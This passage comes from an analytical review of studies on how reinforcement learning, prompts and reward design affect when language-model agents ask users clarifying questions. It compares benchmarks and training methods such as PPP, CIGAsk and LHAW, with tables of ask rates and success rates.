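The models in the mathematics experiments had nobody to ask. Other teams have run reinforcement learning with a simulated user, the condition under which an outcome reward favoured asking in the GRPO example. The models learned to ask more questions in some of these runs and fewer in others, depending largely on the reward. One study reports that the ask rate rose slightly after training that rewarded only the final answer.

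### A coding agent with someone to ask

Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct, an open model from ByteDance, on two kinds of task. In the code task, the agent reads a project and lists the functions that need editing to fix a bug, but cannot edit them. In the research task, it searches a collection of documents to answer a difficult question. A language model first made the instructions vague, cutting them from an average of 194 words to 11 for code and from 97 to 18 for research. It reduced one question about a missing teenager to the year and what colour shirt "they" were last seen wearing.

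The agent had an ask-user tool, and GPT-5-Nano played a user who had the full instruction. Each simulated user also had one of 20 preferences, such as short questions, questions in Italian or no questions at all. Twelve of these preferences were used in training, and the other eight were kept for testing. Training ran for 200 steps with a variant of GRPO that compares eight attempts at each task.

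The method is called PPP, for productive, proactive and personalised, and its environment is UserVille. The reward is the sum of three parts:

- The task reward checks the agent's result against the known answer.
- The effort reward adds 0.05 if every question is easy for the user. It subtracts 0.1 for each question that the user cannot or will not answer, and 0.5 for each one that requires information beyond the original instruction, such as reading the code.
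- The preference reward adds 0.05 if the agent fully respects the user's preference and subtracts a penalty if it does not.

Some of the preference penalties depend on the number of questions. If the user expects at least three, the agent loses a point for each round of questions short of three. If the user wants none, it loses a point for asking anything.

These penalties can outweigh the rest of the reward because the algorithm limits each attempt's total to between 0 and 1. For example, an agent might complete the task, worth 1 point, after asking two easy questions to a user who expected three. Its reward would be 0.05, almost the same as for a failure. The limits also mean that neither bonus raises the reward of an attempt that earns full marks for the task, and that burdensome questions don't lower the reward of one that scores 0 for the task.

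### What happened to "proactivity"

The table compares the versions that Sun and colleagues trained with different combinations of these rewards, all tested on vague instructions.

| Version | Code: task | Code: proactivity | Code: preference | Research: task | Research: proactivity | Research: preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.59 | 43.70 | 69.07 | 18.20 | 37.60 | 64.76 |
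| All three rewards | 56.26 | 75.55 | 89.26 | 26.63 | 47.69 | 76.85 |
| Task and preference | 53.35 | 37.75 | 94.21 | 23.00 | 44.79 | 77.18 |
| Task and effort | 55.48 | 87.15 | 47.25 | 26.60 | 47.42 | 55.48 |
| Task only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 57.43 | 25.45 | 39.60 | 48.21 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that training an agent only for task success harms its ability to interact, and they describe a notable decline in proactivity during that training. The final proactivity scores give little support for the claim of a decline. With the task reward alone, the score fell by 1.25 points on code and rose by 2.00 on research. Even if every combination of task and preference counted as an independent observation, the margins of error would be about ±1.4 and ±3.0 points, so neither change is clearly larger than chance.

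The preference score fell by 11.64 points on code and 16.55 on research. But the score covers only tasks on which the agent asked at least one question, so it mostly reflects how the agent asked, such as whether it used the right language or format. The agent trained on task success alone must still have asked some questions, because otherwise it would have no preference score.

Proactivity doesn't measure how often the agent asks either. A session scores 1 if it required little effort from the user, and 0 if any question took more effort than that or if the agent got a vague task wrong without asking. An agent that never asks and gets 42 of 100 vague tasks right would score 42, assuming that a correct answer without questions counts as low effort. So would an agent that asks on all 100 tasks and asks a burdensome question in 58 of them.

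Asking more questions can lower a session's score, because the hardest question determines it. If each question has a 90% chance of being easy, the chance of scoring 1 falls from 90% with one question to 59% with five. The same trained agent's score on code also ranged from 74.85 to 89.45, depending on which of five models played the user.

A high proactivity score does imply a minimum ask rate. If *A* is the ask rate, *c* is the share of tasks the agent gets right when it doesn't ask, and *S* is the proactivity score as a fraction, then:

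*S* ≤ *A* + (1 − *A*)*c*, so *A* ≥ (*S* − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*)

If the agent is right half the time when it doesn't ask, the version trained with the task and effort rewards must have asked on at least 74% of code tasks to score 87.15, compared with about 50% before training. Under the same assumption, the 42.45 scored by the version trained on the task reward alone implies no minimum rate of asking.

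### The missing ask rate

Sun and colleagues do not report the ask rate of the agent trained on task success alone. Their results over the course of training compare different pairs of agents, so a result for one version can easily pass for a result about another:

| Measurement | Compared with the version trained on all three rewards |
|---|---|
| Proactivity and preference scores | Task reward only |
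| Number and difficulty of questions | Version without the effort reward |
| Scores on eight unseen preferences | Version without the preference reward |

The version without the effort reward asked more and more questions that were hard or impossible for the user to answer. According to its description, this version kept the preference reward, including the penalty for asking fewer than three questions when the user expected more. That penalty may have caused the extra questions. This version also had the lowest proactivity score on code, 37.75, so proactivity can fall while the number of questions rises.

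Preliminary runs in the appendix come closer to the missing figure. Without the bonuses and penalties, the agent asked an average of 4.65 questions, of which 51% were good. Adding the penalties reduced the average to 0.81 questions, 90% of them good. Adding the bonuses as well raised it to 1.10, with 93% good. Before training, the model averaged about 0.5 questions per code task.

The description doesn't specify whether the run with 4.65 questions used the task reward alone. If it did, training on task success with a user present greatly increased asking. If the preference reward was still active, it could have caused the increase.

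The GRPO formula gives no clear prediction for this case. Before training, access to the user did not improve the model's results on vague tasks, so the task reward may at first have favoured neither asking nor guessing. It would have begun to favour asking only once the model learned to ask useful questions or use the answers better.

### Asking on vague tasks but not precise ones

With all three rewards, the ask rate on vague instructions rose from 50% to 100% on code and from 51% to 85% on research. It stayed low on precise instructions, so the agent had not learned to ask every time. Training included one precise version of each task for every 12 vague ones. The average number of questions per code task rose from about 0.5 to 1.2, and most of the added questions were easy to answer.

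It is unclear which user preferences these ask rates cover. If they cover all 20, a rate of 100% means the agent asked questions even of users who had said they wanted none.

The agent also asked more questions on a task it had not trained on. When Sun and colleagues gave it 100 vague bug reports to fix in full, with real edits and tests, it asked an average of 1.8 questions, up from about 0.1 before training. Its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% on vague reports and fell from 55.8% to about 53% on complete ones. With only 100 tasks, either change in success rate could be due to chance.

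A study with 33 participants gives some idea of how people perceived the trained agent's questions. The participants worked with GPT-5, the original Seed-OSS model and the trained agent without knowing which was which. They could answer questions, give feedback and inspect the resulting code. They received $5 per task, or about $30 an hour, which implies that each task took roughly ten minutes.

The participants criticised GPT-5 and the original model for sometimes asking nothing and for starting to write code too early. They credited the trained agent with asking clarifying questions often, but complained that its questions could be too numerous, too general or repeated. Sometimes it repeated itself when a participant could not supply the details it asked for. The summary doesn't show how common each complaint was. A simulated user with the full instruction can answer any question about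 what the vague version left out, which may have encouraged the agent to ask for more than a person could provide.

### Training on the answer alone

In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report the figure missing from the PPP experiment, though for a simpler task. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about company finances. Some questions omitted a detail, such as the year, and the model could ask a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, up to three clarifying questions.

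Their full method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the score for the final answer. An information reward measures how much the user's reply raises the probability that a fixed copy of the model assigns to the correct answer. An ambiguity bonus adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous question and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous question or asks about a clear one. The table shows the effect of adding each reward.

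| Training | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0% | 0% | 0.581 |
| Answer reward only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Answer and information rewards | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Answer reward and ambiguity bonus | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Reinforcement learning with only the answer reward raised the ask rate on ambiguous questions from 0% to 8.7%. If 16% of the test questions were ambiguous, as in the dataset overall, the margin of error is about ±3 points. An outcome reward can encourage asking when a user can answer. But the model started at zero, so the experiment could not have shown a decrease. Each version also comes from a single training run, and the prompt told the model to ask if a question was ambiguous.

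The increase may have been small because the fine-tuned model rarely asked questions, which left GRPO few to reinforce. The ambiguity bonus helps because a single attempt that asks immediately receives a reward 0.6 higher than the others in its group, even if its final answer is no better.

The quality of the user's replies also mattered. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the simulated user, the full method's ask rate on ambiguous questions fell from 87.3% to 46.2%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 85.6%. In a check of eight cases, the smaller simulator's replies matched what the user meant once, while the larger one's matched every time. Under the same reward rules, the agent learned to ask less when the answers were less useful, as expected from the GRPO formula.

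An agent trained with tools can also ask often without a special reward for questions. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) tested a trained agent on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, after hiding identifiers that the user had given. The agent asked in 76% of these cases, but that figure alone doesn't show whether training made it ask more or less often. Extra rewards for asking the user to fill such gaps did not improve success on new tasks, partly because they changed the training signal in only 2–7% of groups.

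### Rewarding the question itself

Three other projects reward the quality of questions without including the agent's task success in the reward. *SpeakRL* trains a whole agent to book hotels, restaurants and trains. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trains CLARITI, a separate model that writes questions for a coding agent. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate clarifier that can step in during customer-service tasks.

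| Method | What the reward measures | Questions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpeakRL | Correct format and a judge's rating of the question | Not counted; turns fell from 8.12 to 5.82 | 25.6% → 46.2% |
| CLARITI | Relevance, answerability, variety and lack of repetition | 3.0 per issue, against 5.1 for GPT-5 | 36.8%, level with GPT-5 |
| Information-gain clarifier | How much the reply helps to predict the user's goal | Clarifier calls fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task | 14.9% → 17.8% |

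SpeakRL's format reward gives full marks only to an output that contains both reasoning and a clarifying question. Every training dialogue includes an ambiguity the agent must ask about, and the reward does not penalise unnecessary questions, a limitation the paper acknowledges. This setup directly encourages asking, so the large gain in success is weak evidence of what an outcome reward would do.

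Shorter conversations don't show that SpeakRL's agent asked fewer questions. Unfinished conversations can run to a limit of 20 turns, so completing more tasks would by itself shorten the average conversation.

Reinforcement learning may not have been essential to the gain. A version trained with DPO reached 45.7%, within the margin of error of SpeakRL's 46.2%. Each DPO training pair contrasted a successful dialogue that included clarification with a failed one that skipped it. SFT on the successful dialogues reached only 28.8%. DPO and SpeakRL both provide a training signal that favours asking over not asking, which imitation alone doesn't provide.

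CLARITI's rewards come from an analysis of which missing details matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig removed different kinds of information from bug reports, which lowered a coding agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to implement the fix, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish a firm ranking. The researchers also found that users can more easily answer questions about behaviour they can observe than about the software's internal state. CLARITI learned to ask questions that were relevant and answerable.

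CLARITI asks its questions once, before the coding agent starts, and every report in the test was incomplete. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently it asks but doesn't test whether it can tell when to ask. The 41% reduction in questions is relative to GPT-5, not to the same model before training, so it doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made the model ask less.

Deng and colleagues do make that comparison. After each tool call, their clarifier, Qwen3-1.7B, can ask the user a question or stay silent. The reward for asking is:

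reward = (1 ÷ *L*) × [log *P*(goal | history, question, reply) − log *P*(goal | history)]

Here *L* is the length of the user's true goal in tokens. A reply that makes the goal easier to predict earns a positive reward, an unhelpful exchange can earn a negative one, and staying silent earns 0. By step 200 of training, the average reward had reached about 0.15, which means the exchange raised the typical probability of each token in the goal by about 16%. The simulated user revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that the clarifier could not earn a reward by vaguely asking for more information.

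After training, calls to the clarifier fell from 4.2 to 1.3 per task, while average success rose from 14.9% to 17.8%. Without any clarifier, success was 15.4%, so the untrained clarifier's questions had not helped, and asking fewer of them improved results. The gain in success is uncertain because the tests used only 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. On the retail tasks, the rise from 16.5% to 18.3% amounts to about two extra tasks. More persuasively, all five agents paired with the trained clarifier did better than they did without a clarifier, by an average of 3.7 points.

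Two other rewards also reduced the number of calls, but they lowered the success rate. Rewarding the agent according to a judge's rating of each question brought calls down to 2.9 and success down to 13.2%. Rewarding it for how predictable the goal was after the reply, without subtracting how predictable it had been before, brought them down to 2.4 and 12.8%. An agent can therefore ask fewer questions after reinforcement learning whether its results improve or get worse.

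The best number of questions may also be higher than 1.3. When Deng and colleagues forced the clarifier to ask and varied the maximum number of questions, average success peaked at more than 21% with an intermediate limit, then levelled off or declined.

### Isolating the effect of the user

Reinforcement learning can either increase or reduce asking. PPP, CIGAsk and the information-gain clarifier all use GRPO or a close variant, but the first two increased the ask rate, while the third cut the number of calls by more than two-thirds. The reward and the usefulness of the replies explain these results better than the algorithm does. These studies therefore count against the broad claim that reinforcement learning trains models out of asking, but not against the narrower claim that it does so when it rewards task results and nobody is available to answer.

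A test of the narrower claim should start from a model that already asks fairly often, so that its ask rate can move in either direction. Seed-OSS, which asks on 50% of vague code tasks, is a good candidate. Sun and colleagues have trained two versions of it on the task reward alone, one with vague instructions and no user, and the other with a user to ask. If researchers gave both versions an ask-user tool and the same vague tasks, any difference in their ask rates would mainly reflect whether a user was available to answer during training. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a difference between 50% and 40% would take about 385 tasks per version, and the existing code test has 488.

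## Agents that are told they may ask

An agent that never asks questions may be unable to tell what information is missing, or it may notice the gap and go ahead anyway. Telling the agent it may ask is one way to find out which is true. If it then asks good questions, it still has the ability but doesn't use it by default. In Ambig-SWE, stronger encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask far more often but had no effect on Qwen 3 Coder, so the reason for not asking differs between models.

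Researchers vary widely in how strongly they encourage agents to ask. Some only tell the agent that it may ask if it needs to. Others warn it that the task is probably incomplete, which leaves less for it to notice on its own, and some force it to ask before it can answer. Only the first approach tests whether an agent can both notice missing information and decide to ask about it.

### Mathematics problems with a piece missing

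In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models 1,311 incomplete problems, made by deleting a premise or the goal from complete ones. One original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed from 20 feet per minute to inches per second. Deleting the premise removes the speed, so that the bicycle is only described as "traveling", and deleting the goal removes the question.

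One prompt contained only the problem, while the other told the model to ask a clarifying question if it needed information and otherwise to answer. The table averages the ask rates of the five models over two sources of problems.

| Problem | Problem only | Told to ask if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | 26% | 50% |
| Missing goal | 16% | 49% |
| Complete | 2% | 4% |

Huang and colleagues summarise the change as a rise from about 25% to about 50%. The models still rarely asked questions about complete problems. When a premise was missing, 86–95% of their questions addressed it, depending on the model and source. When the goal was missing, 90–100% did.

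Part of the rise could come from a difference in how the researchers counted questions. When models received only the problem, DeepSeek-R1 judged whether each reply asked for information. When they also received the instruction, a script searched for the word "clarification", which the prompt had told them to put at the start of any question. DeepSeek-R1 also judged whether the questions asked for the right information, although it was one of the five models tested and had helped write the incomplete problems.

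Even with the instruction, the models asked questions about only half of the incomplete problems. The reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Plus suggest part of the reason. In the traces where these models failed to ask about a missing premise, they recognised that they needed to ask about a fifth of the time and tried to fill the gap themselves about three-quarters of the time. In one case, the model concluded in its trace that it should request more details and drafted the question, but replied with an answer instead.

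Agents failed differently when the goal was missing. They recognised the need to ask in only 4–5% of these traces, and in about 98% they made up a goal and worked towards it. Permission to ask does little to help an agent that has not noticed that information is missing. The judge read only the first ten steps of longer traces, so it may have missed cases where the agent recognised the need to ask later.

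### A separate agent to look for gaps

In March 2026, Edwards and Schuster reported testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on underspecified SWE-bench tasks. They had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code, which raised the share of resolved tasks from 61.20% to 69.40%. If the test used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, that is 41 more tasks, and the margin of error on the difference is about ±6 percentage points.

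The scaffold separated the decision to ask from the work of fixing the bug by giving one agent the job of checking the instruction. It did not retrain the model, so the gain suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can identify useful missing information but often doesn't look for it while coding. This is consistent with how rarely it asked in ClarifyCodeBench.

The share of resolved tasks doesn't measure how often an agent asks questions. A second agent also adds computation and reads the task again, and either could raise that share even if nobody answered its questions. Running the same scaffold with a user who gives no information would show how much of the gain comes from the answers.

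A model can still miss gaps when it looks for them separately. *CONTRA* compared its own method with Edwards and Schuster's scaffold on ClarifyCodeBench, with a limit of five questions. Its method collects many possible questions and then discards the unnecessary ones, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to ask. It had a higher F1 score than the scaffold with all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method's developers ran this comparison, so it is not neutral, but the result is consistent with the decision to ask being a weak point.

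### Search agents with permission and with a warning

A search agent often discovers that a request is ambiguous only after it has found several answers that fit. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark for this situation with 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that contain 463 ambiguities. One question originally asked about a game that had won a particular bronze prize. The altered version says only that the game "won an award", which is true of two games by the same studio. The agent can search, answer, or ask a simulated user, who names the prize if asked about it.

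Tao and colleagues call their standard prompt neutral, but it already permits the agent to ask questions. It describes the question tool and instructs the agent to use it if the search results cannot identify a single answer. Their "guided" prompt adds that most questions are deliberately vague, that the user has the distinguishing facts, and that the agent should ask whenever two candidate answers fit. The guided prompt therefore tests how agents behave after being warned that most questions are vague.

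| Model | Questions per task, permission | Questions per task, warning | On target, warning | Correct answers, permission | Correct answers, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.81 | 1.40 | 88% | 40.8% | 53.1% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 0.84 | 1.40 | 88% | 43.1% | 50.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.49 | 1.19 | 92% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.58 | 1.05 | 90% | 39.8% | 38.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 84% | 16.1% | 15.2% |
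| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.07 | 0.42 | 91% | 12.3% | 14.6% |

Across the ten models that completed both conditions, the warning nearly doubled the average number of questions per task, from 0.55 to 1.05. The average task contains 2.2 ambiguities, but the agents are somewhat less reluctant to ask than these low counts suggest, because a run ends at the first wrong answer. An agent that guesses wrongly at the first ambiguity never reaches the others.

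Asking more clarifying questions recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy was 81.0% without the ambiguity and 40.2 points lower with it. The warning raised its accuracy by 12.3 points, about 31% of that loss. By the same calculation, Doubao recovered 25% and MiniMax recovered none.

Agents often kept searching when they could have asked. On 146 ambiguous steps that nine of the models all reached, agents succeeded 93% of the time when they searched and then asked, 57% when they guessed after three searches or fewer, and 52% when they guessed after more than three. Tao and colleagues take the repeated searches as a sign that agents had often seen several candidates and still did not ask. That is plausible, but the agents chose when to ask, and the steps that prompted more searching may also have been harder.

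### Optional and compulsory questions

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark of search agents, tested what happens when an agent has no choice about asking. Each of its 210 questions fits both an obscure target and a famous alternative. One describes a team sport in which players hit a fast projectile and opponents try to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, a Swiss game played with a puck, but baseball also fits. The simulated user knows the distinguishing details but replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

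The prompt permits questions and tells agents to identify everything that is missing before they answer. GPT-5, the best of 17 models, still answered only 13.7% correctly, compared with 67.9% when it received the hidden details at the start. Deng and colleagues then took 50 of the questions and required agents to ask a minimum number of their own before answering. The table compares results when asking was optional, with up to 20 rounds available, with results when agents had to ask at least ten questions.

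| Model | Average questions, optional | Correct, optional | Average questions, compulsory | Correct, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.90 | 20% | 11.56 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.54 | 10% | 12.62 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.78 | 8% | 10.46 | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.76 | 8% | 14.92 | 2% |

GPT-5 could evidently ask much more useful questions than it did. With only 50 questions, the margin of error on its 20-point gain is about ±17 points. The gains for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. GPT-4o-mini asked the most questions but did not benefit. In a separate count, 22% of its questions were useful, compared with 38% of GPT-5's.

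Requiring a model to ask questions tests whether it can obtain information, but not whether it would have noticed that it needed any. The model also still has to work out what to ask. GPT-5's 40% is far below its score when given the hidden details, partly because yes-or-no answers reveal little. GPT-5 reached 25.7% on the full benchmark when questions were optional and the user could reply freely.

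#### Successive models

Deng and colleagues report that the ability to interact stagnated over 15 months, while scores on BrowseComp, a set of difficult but complete search questions, rose sevenfold. Their trend follows accuracy, which stayed around 6–14%, and not how often the models asked. Multiplying each model's average number of rounds by the share it spent on questions gives an estimate of the questions per task:

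| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 1.6 | Claude Sonnet 4: 0.7 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-72B: 2.4 | Qwen3-235B: 1.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 0.5 | GPT-5: 1.3 |

The number of questions fell in two model families and rose in the third. The newer of the two Claude models asked fewer questions than the older one, whereas in Ambig-SWE, Sonnet 4 asked more often than Sonnet 3.5 under the neutral prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning, asked about 2.9 questions per task, more than any other model except GPT-4o-mini. These results don't fit a general decline in asking, although each comparison is between finished models that differ in many ways.

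### How much a question tool recovers

Trinh and colleagues also used HiL-Bench, whose ask rates for individual gaps appear above, to measure how much performance coding agents recovered when they could ask questions. The agents had a question tool, run by a language model that supplied the missing fact if a question targeted a particular gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". The tasks were designed to be almost impossible without the tool. The table shows the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

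| Model | Databases, full information | Databases, question tool | Software, full information | Software, question tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These results look worse than the ask rates because an agent must close every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of closing each of four gaps, it would close all four in 0.61⁴, or 14%, of attempts. At least one of three independent attempts would then succeed on about 36% of tasks, close to the 39.3% it achieved.

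The software results leave more room for reluctance or failure to notice, since no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps there.

### Three responses to an invitation

Some models ask good questions once a prompt invites them to. After DiscoBench's warning, GLM-5.1 asked more than twice as many questions, 92% of them were on target, and its accuracy rose by ten points. The reasoning models in the mathematics test also asked well when invited, but only on the half of the problems where they asked at all. A default against asking explains these models' low rate of uninvited questions better than a lost ability does.

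Other models ask questions with little regard for whether they are needed or useful. Llama 3.1 70B did this in Ambig-SWE when the prompts encouraged questions. GPT-4o-mini, which asked many questions in InteractComp, is a milder case, because every task there was ambiguous and the problem was what it asked. So if a model asks more often after being told it may, that alone is poor evidence that it has recovered its judgement about when and what to ask.

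A few models still rarely ask. GLM-4.5 spent 0.25% of its rounds in InteractComp on questions, or about one question in every 58 tasks. Qwen3.6-Max asked six times as often after DiscoBench's warning, but still averaged less than one question for every two tasks. More than 90% of its questions were on target, so it could write good ones. But it may have asked only in the most obvious cases, so its accuracy might drop if it asked more often.

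### Why recovery does not identify the cause

If a model starts asking questions once it is told it may, that does not show which training stage taught it not to ask. This result is expected if reinforcement learning discouraged questions without damaging the model's ability to notice missing information, but also if the model learned not to ask from example responses or preference data. It would favour one stage over another only if it were more likely after that stage, and there is no good evidence that it is. Earlier chat models also asked more when told they could, as GPT-4o did in NoisyToolBench.

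A model that does not recover is no easier to explain. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on different mixtures of mathematics problems, using final answers from DeepSeek-R1 as examples. They then tested each version with the prompt that invites questions. These are the results for problems from MATH 500:

| Problems in the training examples | Asked, missing premise | Asked, complete problem | Complete problems solved |
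|---|---|---|---|
| Complete only | 0.5% | 0% | 73% |
| Incomplete only | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 78% | 4% | 73% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone produced one model that almost never asked for clarification, even when told it could, and another that always asked. Neither model was trained with reward, although the teacher model they imitated had been through reinforcement learning. Imitation alone could therefore explain why Qwen 3 Coder persistently did not ask for clarification in Ambig-SWE.

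When Huang and colleagues trained on both kinds of problem but included DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as well as its answers, the rate at which the student model asked for missing premises fell from 78% to 57%. Learning to imitate long reasoning seems to have made the model less likely to ask.

Trinh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a 32-billion-parameter model for asking about more of the gaps in its instructions with fewer irrelevant questions. They report that both its questions and its success rate improved, and that the gains carried over between software and database tasks. This shows that a suitable reward can teach a model to ask, but it does not reveal why the behaviour was missing before.

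Invitations would be more informative if researchers used them on checkpoints from before and after a single training stage. The ask rates below are hypothetical and refer to incomplete tasks:

| Checkpoint | No invitation | Permission to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40% | 80% |
| After, if only the default changed | 10% | 80% |
| After, if the loss went deeper | 10% | 20% |

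If a model asks no questions when it hasn't been invited to, we can't tell whether it would ask with permission. If it asks about gaps in the task once it is told it may, it still notices them. If it still doesn't ask, that could mean that it no longer notices gaps or that it has become resistant to the prompt, and a further run in which it must ask questions would help show which. The invitation should give permission without warning that something is missing, because a warning could hide a loss in the model's ability to notice gaps.

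## Whether agents skip only the questions they do not need

An agent may ask fewer questions because it needs less information from the user. A more capable model might find the cutoff for inactive customers in the billing code and build the export correctly without asking anyone. In that case, a falling ask rate is a sign of progress. Ask rates alone can't test this explanation, because they don't show whether the agent would have guessed correctly without asking.

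### When a question is worth asking

An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of interrupting the user. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write the rule this way:

ask question *q* if *V*(after *q*) − *V*(now) > *c*

*V*(now) is the expected value of the best action given what the agent currently believes. *V*(after *q*) is the expected value of the best action after the user replies, averaged over the possible replies. *c* is the penalty for asking one question.

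Suppose a correct export scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.05. If the agent is 60% sure that the cutoff is 90 days, guessing has an expected score of 0.6. A reply that settles the cutoff raises this to 1, a gain of 0.4, so the agent should ask. If the agent instead finds "90 days" in the billing code and becomes 97% sure, the gain drops to 0.03, which is less than the 0.05 subtracted for asking, so it should go ahead without asking. If the stakes were higher and a correct export scored 10, the same 3% doubt would make the gain 0.3, and the agent should ask.

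An agent decides whether to ask based on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right. If it is 97% sure but right only 60% of the time, it will skip questions it needs even if nothing has made it reluctant to ask. Skipped questions that would have helped are evidence against the claim that agents skip only the questions they don't need, but they don't prove that training made agents reluctant to ask.

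### Equal ask rates, different mistakes

A model that asks fewer questions because it has become better at inferring missing information should skip only the questions whose answers it would have guessed correctly, while a model whose question-asking has been suppressed should also skip questions whose answers it would have guessed wrong. The table shows two hypothetical models, each given 100 tasks with missing information.

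| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where its guess would be right | 70 | 70 |
| Asked on those tasks | 5 | 21 |
| Tasks where its guess would be wrong | 30 | 30 |
| Asked on those tasks | 25 | 9 |
| Ask rate | 30% | 30% |
| Wrong guesses made without asking | 5 | 21 |

Both models ask on 30 tasks, but Model B makes four times as many wrong guesses. If an earlier checkpoint had asked on 60 tasks, including 25 of the 30 where a guess would fail, then moving from that checkpoint to Model A would have removed only needless questions, while moving to Model B would also have removed 16 useful ones.

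To fill in such a table, researchers would run each model with the question tool switched off to see which guesses succeed, then run it again with the tool on. The studies below test finished models instead of checkpoints, so they can show whether an agent's not asking is harmless, but not which stage of training produced that behavior.

*CLEAT* (2026), which presents a method for training agents to ask for clarification, reports that agents built with different methods can ask at similar rates but differ substantially in how accurately they judge whether a question is needed. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, 2026) compared eight models on customer-service tasks and found that, for the same demand on the user's attention, the most efficient models gained more than twice as much from their questions as the others.

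### Sorting gaps by their consequences

*LHAW*, which the data company Scale AI released in February 2026, comes closest to sorting the gaps in an agent's task by whether a guess would succeed. It contains 285 incomplete variants of long tasks from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro.

A language model picks out pieces of information in each instruction. It rates each one on how much damage a wrong value would do and how easily an agent could guess the right one. The pipeline then deletes one or two pieces, favouring those that are important and hard to guess. In one payroll task, it deletes the request to calculate each employee's total earnings but leaves the names of the input files and the columns of the output.

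Agents then attempt each variant several times without a user, and the results decide its class:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt fails.
- **Divergent:** some attempts succeed, but the results vary.
- **Benign:** every attempt succeeds despite the gap.

The benchmark has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign variants. A language model also checks for deletions that merely create a different valid task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" might become "find all users", which needs no question.

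#### Ask rates and the gain per question

In the main experiment, agents could question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table shows the share of attempts in which each model asked, followed by the gain per question, which is the rise in the percentage of variants solved in at least one of three attempts, divided by the number of questions. The prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to use the question tool for any missing details, so the models probably asked more often than they would have without a warning.

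| Model | MCP-Atlas: asked | Gain per question | TheAgentCompany: asked | Gain per question | SWE-Bench Pro: asked | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 0.07 | 87% | 0.04 | 81% | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0.15 | 48% | 0.08 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 0.17 | 79% | 0.04 | 11% | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.24 | 12% | 0.06 |
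| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 0.15 | 32% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 asked far more often than Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on MCP-Atlas and TheAgentCompany it gained less per question. On MCP-Atlas, it asked about 480 questions and solved a share of variants 32 percentage points higher than it did without a user. Opus 4.5 gained 31 points from about 210 questions. A judge model flagged excessive questioning in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included questions, compared with 15% for Opus 4.5 and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. An agent could evidently ask far fewer questions than GPT-5.2 and gain almost as much, as the benign explanation requires.

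Gemini 3 Pro's gain of 0.24 per question on TheAgentCompany is less impressive than it looks. Its overall gain of 4.8 points amounts to about four variants. Dividing 4.8 by 0.24 implies that it asked only 20 questions, which is hard to reconcile with asking in 18% of 255 attempts, since that would take at least 46.

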